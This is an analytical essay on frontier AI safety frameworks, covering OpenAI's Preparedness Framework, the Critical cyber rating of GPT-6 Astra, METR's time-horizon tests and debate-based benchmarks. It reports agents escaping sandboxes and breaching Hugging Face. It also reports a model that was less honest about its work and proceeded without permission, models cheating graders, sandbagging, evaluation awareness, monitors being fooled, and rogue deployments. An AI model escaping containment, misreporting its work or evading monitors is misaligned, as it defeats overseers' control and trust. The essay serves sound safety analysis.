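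The consequences of crossing the threshold are now a bigger weakness than either. Under the 2024 policy, a model that crossed it needed stronger security and a convincing case about its goals before the company could go ahead. Under the July 2026 policy, crossing it leads to plans, reports and outside review, but whether the company must delay depends on what competitors are doing. In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with its rivals.

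Anthropic's delay of pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, to January 2027 is some evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety. It is weaker evidence that the framework constrains the company. The policy allowed the delay but didn't require it, unless Anthropic had a clear lead or its competitors already had strong protections. Without either condition, the executives who chose to delay could have chosen to continue.

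## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its Critical cyber level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still requires the company to stop developing a model once it becomes capable enough, and to resume only after working out suitable protections. Anthropic gave up a similar promise in February 2026. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023 and replaced it with a second version in April 2025. In August 2026, the company had to apply the rule after tests suggested that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, could break into well-defended computer systems without human help.

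### High and Critical in 2023 and 2025

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company graded each model on each kind of danger as low, medium, high or critical, once without protections and once with them. OpenAI could release a model that scored medium or below with protections, and could continue developing one that scored high or below with them. If a model still scored critical with protections, OpenAI could continue only the work to make it safer.

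OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only the two upper levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". The levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical is that, for several months, developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so a laboratory would probably meet it well before OpenAI's, even allowing for different baselines.

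The table compares the two versions on cyberattacks. An unknown flaw, often called a zero-day, is one the software's maker has not yet discovered.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High: ability | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
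| High: duties | Harden security; release only if protections bring the score down to medium | Meet a High security standard; protect against misuse before release, and against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| Critical: ability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | The same, except that "all software projects" becomes "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
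| Critical: duties | Continue development only if protections bring the score down to high; release only at medium | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard; keep sufficient safeguards in place during development |

The 2023 and 2025 versions also differ in how OpenAI judges protections. In 2023 it planned to rerun its ability tests on the protected model to see whether the score fell. By 2025 it called this flawed. A model that refuses every test question scores as if it lacked the ability, even though a cleverer prompt might still draw it out. OpenAI now lists the ways harm could happen, matches each with protections, and tests those protections separately. An internal Safety Advisory Group then advises on whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides, and the board can reverse that decision.

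The new method is better, but its target is vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the blog ailabwatch, found the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI generally did not state how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked, which left the framework with little force as a commitment. The earlier target, a score of medium, was at least fixed, although OpenAI measured it badly.

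In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence to release them, which is an inability argument, and that systems able to create severe risks would arrive soon. It also treated any test result as a lower bound on what a model could do, because better software around the model might bring out more capability. OpenAI described safeguards for the High level over several pages but gave no such description for the Critical level. It said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

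### A clause about less careful rivals

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

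OpenAI's framework starts with a duty and lists the conditions under which the company may relax it, whereas Anthropic's July 2026 policy promises a delay only under certain conditions. OpenAI's arrangement is stricter as written, but it still ties the company's standard to the behaviour of others. If a rival released a Critical model with a filter that blocks half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could switch to a filter that blocks 60 percent and still comply, provided it judged the added risk to be small. That judgement becomes easier to make as the world becomes more dangerous, because attackers who already have the rival's model gain less from a second one.

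OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it publicly explained why it could release Astra, and it might have had trouble doing so. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Without that knowledge, it could hardly confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

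### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, while the rest of the work continued. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that acts through software tools.

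On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of the company's models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

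OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Ordinary users would get a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. The strongest cyber features would go first to a small group of testers and later to more people working on defence.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The rule requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI halted only part of the work. The partial halt was enough if the new controls supplied the missing standard. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that safeguards for such a model must stop malicious users from developing new attacks with it, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. But OpenAI set no thresholds for meeting these aims, and it published them in the same post that announced Astra's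 safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI's experience supports the claim that repair is slower than capability growth, at least when the repair is a published rule. OpenAI had committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but its models went from High to Critical in about seven months. It had expected to update the framework first, but the update did not appear in time. The engineering was faster than the rule-writing, with only 25 days between the first public warning and the finding that Astra was safe enough to release. Outsiders have to trust the company's account of that engineering because the framework contains no Critical standard to check it against.

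### What the 2023 text would have allowed

Under the 2023 definitions, Astra might not have counted as Critical. One route to Critical required finding unknown flaws in "all software projects", and success against one browser and one operating system falls well short of that. OpenAI's published evidence fits the old definition of High much better. The other route, planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal, has the same wording in both versions, but OpenAI published less evidence about it. The 2025 revision therefore probably covered a dangerous model that the original wording might not have, which supports the view that frameworks can be repaired.

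Under the 2023 text, OpenAI could have continued developing Astra without a pause if its risk had been high, but if it had been critical, protections would have had to lower it to high first. In either case, OpenAI could have released Astra only once its risk was medium or lower. A medium-risk model saves professional attackers time, for example by more than halving how long important tasks take, but does not replace them.

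The release might still have gone ahead. In 2023, OpenAI listed restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible protection, and it did roughly this with Astra's strongest cyber features. Releasing the ordinary version would have depended on repeating the tests with the safeguards switched on. OpenAI no longer uses that method and has not published a medium score for Astra, so people outside the company cannot tell whether the model would have passed.

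The older text also required OpenAI to have "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin a critically dangerous task unless someone explicitly told it to. For a Critical model, this requirement matters more than the scores. In 2026, OpenAI tested for something similar by giving models very hard or impossible tasks in a simulated environment and watching whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, although a model that recognises such a test might behave better in it than elsewhere.

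In 2023, OpenAI wrote a hypothetical Critical cyber forecast in which staff discover a better way of prompting a model and project that it will reach Critical within six months, once training finishes. The company then stops training until protections are ready. In OpenAI's public account of August 2026, the warning came from several days of tests on a model that already existed. OpenAI may have had earlier forecasts that it did not publish, but the warning time it had planned for appears to have shrunk from months to days.

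### The assumption that isolation would hold

Developers test dangerous skills in isolated environments, often called sandboxes, on the assumption that a model's actions there will not affect anything outside. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests left their isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a different model reached the internet during training from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

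According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, the July incident made the company realise that its safety assumptions were not strong enough. OpenAI had already warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. However, the framework required safeguards against a misaligned model only for large-scale internal use, which does not include testing a model's hacking skills.

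The mistake about isolation also affected what OpenAI monitored. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, partly because that work combined strong models with access to sensitive systems and networks. It had not monitored every training run or every other use of a model with tools. Staff who believe that a test has no way out have less reason to watch it, so the same false belief can weaken both isolation and monitoring.

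In July, more than 30 hours passed between the agents' escape and their breach of Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not stop them in that time. This is evidence for the most serious form of the argument from capability, in which designers don't notice that an assumption has failed. Gaps in the company's monitoring weaken that evidence, because they could explain the failure to stop the agents without their having outwitted a watchful overseer.

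These incidents led to more drastic pauses than the Critical threshold did. After July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. After the September incident, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI was evidently willing to stop at real cost, but a framework should ideally make a company stop before an accident happens.

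### What OpenAI rebuilt

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI wanted the new version to cover training as well as release, and to bring monitoring, alignment and security together.

As of the end of November 2026, the April 2025 text appears to be the latest published version of the Preparedness Framework, more than three months after OpenAI announced that it would replace it. Recent entries on the company's *Safety Systems* page include guidelines, incident reports and research on monitoring, but no new Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and Europe and describes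 the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation.

OpenAI partly filled this gap on 29 September, when it published guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. They recommend keeping records that nobody can alter and limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

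That concession is central to the argument from capability. Engineers can reuse much of what they know about one aircraft when they assess the next, but they may not be able to do the same with AI models. For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, in late September after internal tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had described Astra as its best-aligned model, so good results for one model evidently did not carry over to the next.

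The cancellation shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, though not through the Critical level, which measures what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest both favored cancelling, so this was a fairly easy test of the company's restraint.

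OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company now combines its protections. OpenAI distinguishes three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

1. In research, OpenAI cannot yet rely on the model's alignment, so it depends most heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access.
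2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. IT之家 notes that the model may then reach the internet, the company's messages and its code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, controls built into the surrounding system, and live monitoring.
3. In external deployment, the model becomes available to customers, and alignment and system controls again carry more of the weight than they do in research.

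OpenAI also continuously tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This helps the tests keep up as the models become more capable, provided the models try as hard as they can.

OpenAI has published several self-reported figures for how quickly it can react. It replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, the system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both results come from Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The September result is better evidence because OpenAI built the system with the July incident in mind and could expect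 it to catch a repeat.

In November, OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room to stop problems once they are detected. As Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*, every research job needs the system's permission to obtain output from a model, and a job that runs a model as an agent also needs an approved safety case. After an order to stop, the model can continue producing output for at most 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* cautions that the company has released no independent results, and that the 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automated system has intervened.

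That decision takes longer than the shutdown. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and, for the most serious alerts, to pause the work if staff could not show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. With the shutdown, the full response would take about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than a day to reach their target, but too slow for a model that needs 20 minutes. The response time therefore assumes that a model cannot reach its target in less than about an hour.

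### Layers that fail together

OpenAI's main reply to the failure of its sandboxes is what security engineers call defence in depth, which means that if one layer of protection fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. This is a strong reply to the argument from capability because it starts from the premise that individual assumptions will fail.

Suppose a harmful action must get past three layers, each of which fails 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a single ability defeats all three, they can fail together as often as 1 time in 10, in which case the second and third layers add no protection.

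Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the model has an ability that defeats every layer, that the layers otherwise fail independently, and that each layer's overall failure rate is still 1 in 10.

| How the layers fail | Three layers fail together | Four layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| With a 2 percent chance of a shared weakness | About 1 in 49 | About 1 in 50 |
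| Always for the same reason | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

A small chance of a shared weakness makes total failure about 20 times as likely as it would be with independent layers, and means a fourth layer adds almost no protection. A developer that adds layers without asking what could defeat all of them may greatly overestimate its safety.

OpenAI has measured a failure rate close to 1 in 10 for one layer. In its tests with prompts designed to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1 request in 12 got past Astra's refusals. Attackers would not succeed at that rate, because OpenAI had other layers of protection, including programs that screen for misuse. But nobody can calculate the overall rate by multiplying the failure rates of separate layers without knowing whether prompts that beat one layer also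 tend to beat the next.

The safeguards around a model like Astra are likely to share weaknesses. Sandboxes, network barriers and monitoring systems are all software, and the Critical level describes a model that finds unknown flaws in well-defended software. A model that hides its intentions may pass alignment tests and also mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists such dangers, including a model that colludes with the models overseeing it. A further gain in either hacking or deception would weaken several layers at once, so a layered defence that worked well for earlier models could fail for more capable ones.

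The September incident is the best evidence for OpenAI's reply. Isolation failed but monitoring did not, and people could intervene while training was still running. But one success does not show how often both safeguards would fail together, and as far as OpenAI has reported, the model had not tried to disable the monitor.

Some of OpenAI's changes make the layers more independent. Its guidelines prohibit showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to the programs that grade its work in training. Otherwise the model could learn to hide bad intentions from the graders, and alignment training would damage monitoring. Control Room also adds independence because, unlike a monitor, it doesn't have to interpret what a model is doing. It only has to refuse further output, and it works outside the research jobs, so a compromised job cannot simply ignore the order to stop. It still works only if someone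 notices the problem and no copy of the model is running elsewhere.

Other changes may make the layers less independent. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It considers this crucial because the defence would then improve along with the models. That is plausible, and human guards alone would probably fall behind. But if the attacking and defending models come from similar training, they may share blind spots, and a single training error could make one more likely to attack and the other less likely to detect it.Keeping up with AI by using AI no longer requires assuming that people can follow the system, but it does require assuming that the guards won't fail in the same way as the systems they guard.

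OpenAI has since acknowledged that layers may not be enough. On 30 November it wrote that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, and proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It also proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Limiting capability is the most direct remedy left if growing capability weakens every layer at once.

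Eight days earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had similarly proposed that developers agree on a limit they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters pointed out that he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The 2025 framework had the same gap at its Critical level, where OpenAI required a halt until it had specified a standard but left that standard for later.

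## METR's time-horizon tests and the shortage of hard enough tasks

A limit on capability works only if somebody can measure capability. The best-known measure for AI agents is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed it because ordinary test scores reveal little about what a model can do in practice. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express describes how closely researchers and Wall Street investors now study the resulting chart.

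In 2026, METR began to run out of tasks that the strongest models could not do, and inability arguments depend on such tasks.

### From working hours to a score

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, that is two hours.
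2. The model attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the people, and a program grades the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon.

The curve is logistic and can be written as follows, where p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a person:

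p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The horizon h is the task length t at which the probability of success p is one half. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on ratios of time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen.

The results below are invented, for a model that makes 90 attempts at each of four lengths.

| Time the task takes a person | Successful attempts out of 90 | Success rate |
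|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 60 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 30 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 10 | 11% |

A curve with h = 2 hours and b = 1 fits these results. For example, it gives 1 / (1 + 4/2), or one third, for the four-hour tasks. The model's horizon is therefore two hours, although no task in the set takes two hours. Its horizon at 80 percent success is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model has an even chance of success across such tasks overall, but not necessarily on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to the project, so someone who works on it every day might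 need much less time.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

METR anticipated the shortage. In the January 2026 version of its tests, it raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Its progress report the next month already described the larger set as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026).

Claude Opus 4.6 came out that same month, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few to set an upper bound (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on reporting by The Decoder. In May, METR added a warning to its chart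 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Five tasks are too few to give a reliable estimate of a stronger model's time horizon. If such a model succeeds at 80 percent of four-hour tasks and completes two of five 16-hour tasks, a curve through both groups puts its horizon at about 12 hours. If it completes three of the five, the horizon is about 28 hours. If it completes four, its success rate is the same at 4 and 16 hours, so the curve never falls to 50 percent. METR fits its curve to the whole set of tasks, which makes the estimate more stable, but easier tasks can't show where a strong model starts to fail.

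Cheating makes the estimate even less certain. A model may exploit a flaw in the grading program instead of doing the task, and METR found such cases among apparently successful attempts at its long tasks. Software and human reviewers look for these cases, but METR then has to decide how to score them. The same imaginary model might have 18 apparent successes in 30 attempts at the 16-hour tasks, with nine of those successes obtained by cheating.

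| Treatment of the nine attempts | Success rate at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 18 of 30 | About 28 hours |
| Leave them out | 9 of 21 | About 13 hours |
| Count them as failures | 9 of 30 | About 9 hours |

In June 2026, METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. None of the three scoring methods is clearly right. Counting these attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do.

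### Whether the horizon overstates ability

Some critics think the tests were a poor guide long before METR ran out of hard enough tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on contrived tasks. The tasks have answers that a program can check, seldom penalise mistakes and involve no other people or agents. METR acknowledges most of these differences from ordinary work, and found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when a program checks it automatically.

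The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasts that extend the historical trend should allow for this.

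Companies' records of their own work suggest lower ability than the tests do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites such data to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. Part of the gap probably arises because OpenAI's task lengths are based on researchers who know their projects, while METR's are based on testers who don't. OpenAI's figures rose quickly, so they don't suggest that real ability has stopped growing.

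Overstating a model's ability is less dangerous for a safety framework than running out of hard enough tasks. An overestimate triggers safeguards too early, but without those tasks a developer can no longer tell how far the model's ability exceeds what the tests can measure.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that METR ran out of tasks only because it accepts a 50 percent success rate, and that demanding 80 percent would leave plenty of room. He is right that it would leave room. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent but 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The gap is about elevenfold, or roughly three and a half doublings. If horizons double every four months, the stricter standard would delay the shortage of tasks by a little over a year.

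But the stricter standard is a poor measure of some dangers, because an attacker who fails can often try again, whereas an employer needs reliable work. Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, since a model like GPT-5 fails some tasks every time. Even so, a framework that set its threshold at 80 percent success could miss a model that is already useful to criminals.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

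The obvious solution is to write longer tasks. METR and the research group Epoch AI built a test called MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that current agents can complete versions that would take people weeks. Long tasks of this kind are practical because a program can easily check the result.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds "and are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on some abilities. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human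 Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a horizon of about one working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Both figures are third-hand and need caution.

Models did much worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of them useful, so METR can't yet rely on models to write harder tests. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks give METR room to measure further progress, but people must now do the grading, which is slow and works only while they remain better judges than the models.

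Timing long tasks quickly becomes expensive. Twenty tasks of 64 hours each, timed by three people, would require 3,840 hours of paid work. If horizons double every four months, METR would need tasks eight times as long a year later to keep the same margin. Timing those would take 30,720 hours, or about 15 working years. Each task would take a tester about 13 weeks, during which the horizon would grow by about two thirds. METR can ask experts to estimate how long a task takes, as it already does for some, but part of the scale then depends on opinion.

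METR produced a new set of tasks about six months after its warning in May. At four months per doubling, time horizons would have roughly tripled in that time. This is fairly strong evidence that capabilities can grow faster than evaluators repair their tests.

### When a model recognises the test

Even with a large supply of hard tasks, evaluators would still have to assume that a model behaves in the test as it would outside it. But a model that recognizes it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may behave better than usual, or hide an ability by failing on purpose (sandbagging).

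In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

In another 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues found that models secretly broke rules or withheld information less often when they believed they were being tested. A low rate of misconduct in a test may therefore partly reflect that belief.

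The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. OpenAI's recommended limit on how often models may recognise a test in training can cover only detected cases, such as when the model mentions the test in its reasoning.

Evaluators can tell when they are running out of hard enough tasks because scores approach the maximum and confidence intervals widen. They can then print a warning on the chart, as METR did. There may be no such signs of evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that can do week-long tasks could produce the invented results in the first table by deliberately failing most of the long tasks. The curve would fit just as well, so the developer would record a two-hour horizon without noticing a problem.

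That makes evaluation awareness more relevant to the claim that designers can't tell when an assumption has failed. The 2025 studies show that models can recognise tests and behave differently when they do, but not that any model has concealed a dangerous ability from METR.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can read it, or have another model read it, for signs of deliberate failure. METR used this method in 2025 when it tested GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

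The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak and colleagues from several competing AI companies, explained why this works. For a hard task, current models need to write down intermediate steps, because the text serves as their working memory. If a harmful plan takes many steps, some of it will probably appear in the text. But the paper called this opportunity for monitoring fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers could let the text drift away from readable language, and rewarding pleasant-looking reasoning could teach models to write what graders want to see. New kinds of model might also reason without text. The paper urged developers to track how readable the reasoning remains and to weigh this in decisions about training and release.

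In early 2026, METR still found the assumption sound. It learned from four companies how their best models worked, and compared performance with and without written reasoning on four benchmarks. These models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so METR thought monitoring the text was likely to work.

METR also placed a researcher inside Anthropic to test the company's monitors by acting in place of an AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Much of the protection therefore depends on access to a model's reasoning, and it would weaken if the model's notes stopped reflecting its plans.

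OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become less reliable as evidence with Astra. The assumption that supported METR's view of GPT-5 had thus begun to weaken about a year later. Developers can partly detect this loss by measuring how much a model depends on its written reasoning. But even a careful reader of the text alone may not notice when reasoning that reads well is incomplete.

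### Investigators inside the companies

An outside investigator can combine test scores with information that public tests don't provide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored the models.

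METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents were able to do, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR could reach this conclusion without an exact time horizon because it also had company records, past incidents and eight open-ended challenges to draw on, and because agents showed significant weaknesses in strategy and stealth.

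The conclusion still rested partly on an inability argument, and METR expected it to become outdated. METR predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. Its later 11-week study at Anthropic shows that deeper access is possible, at least at one company.

Access also depends on the companies' consent. In the trial, any company could withdraw without the public finding out, and each could redact its own information. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected some decisions, including which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly supported nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR has only about 30 people and receives free computing credits from the companies it examines, so it has little leverage if one of them refuses.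 A law could require access, but investigators would still need tests they trusted.

### Tests in which models criticise each other

If people can no longer write hard questions or check complete answers, they may still be able to judge a narrow claim of error. For example, someone who can't check a 50-page proof can often decide whether one step follows from the one before it, once a critic has pointed to that step. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built on this idea.

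The test works as a contest between a model that sets questions and a model that answers them.

1. The first model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model looks for faults, and a single confirmed fault removes the question.
2. The second model answers the question or gives up.
3. The first model accepts the answer or identifies a specific error, or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check.
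4. The two models can debate the criticism before other models vote on it. If the vote isn't unanimous, people decide that one point.

The second model wins if no criticism of its answer stands. The probability of this follows a logistic curve like METR's:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

Here s is the strength of the answering model and d is the difficulty of the question. If they are equal, the model wins half the time, and if s is one unit higher, it wins 73 percent of the time. Both s and d come from the contest results, so nobody has to time people on the questions.

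Marro and colleagues tried this in mathematics with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 fields, for a total of 352 questions, and the models made 2,464 attempts to answer them. People with advanced degrees spent about 90 hours judging disputes. The resulting ranking broadly agreed with results from three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). Scores from part of the data correctly predicted 92 percent of the remaining results, compared with 65 percent for a simple baseline.

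When GPT-3.5 or another model replaced the human judges, the ranking hardly changed, even though GPT-3.5 was the worst at answering the questions. Judging a specific criticism seems to have been much easier than solving the problem. This is the finding most relevant to oversight because it supports the argument that people can check work they could not produce, although the weak models were only stand-ins for people facing a superhuman system.

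The method works only where critics can point to errors that others can check. This is often possible in mathematics and programming, but may not be in disputes about policy or ethics. Marro and colleagues stress that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer correct, since a stronger critic might later find a mistake. Evaluators can rerun the same questions with better critics. But if models learned to make errors too subtle for this process to catch, the test would give false assurance. If people could no longer judge even narrow points, the test would need to be replaced.

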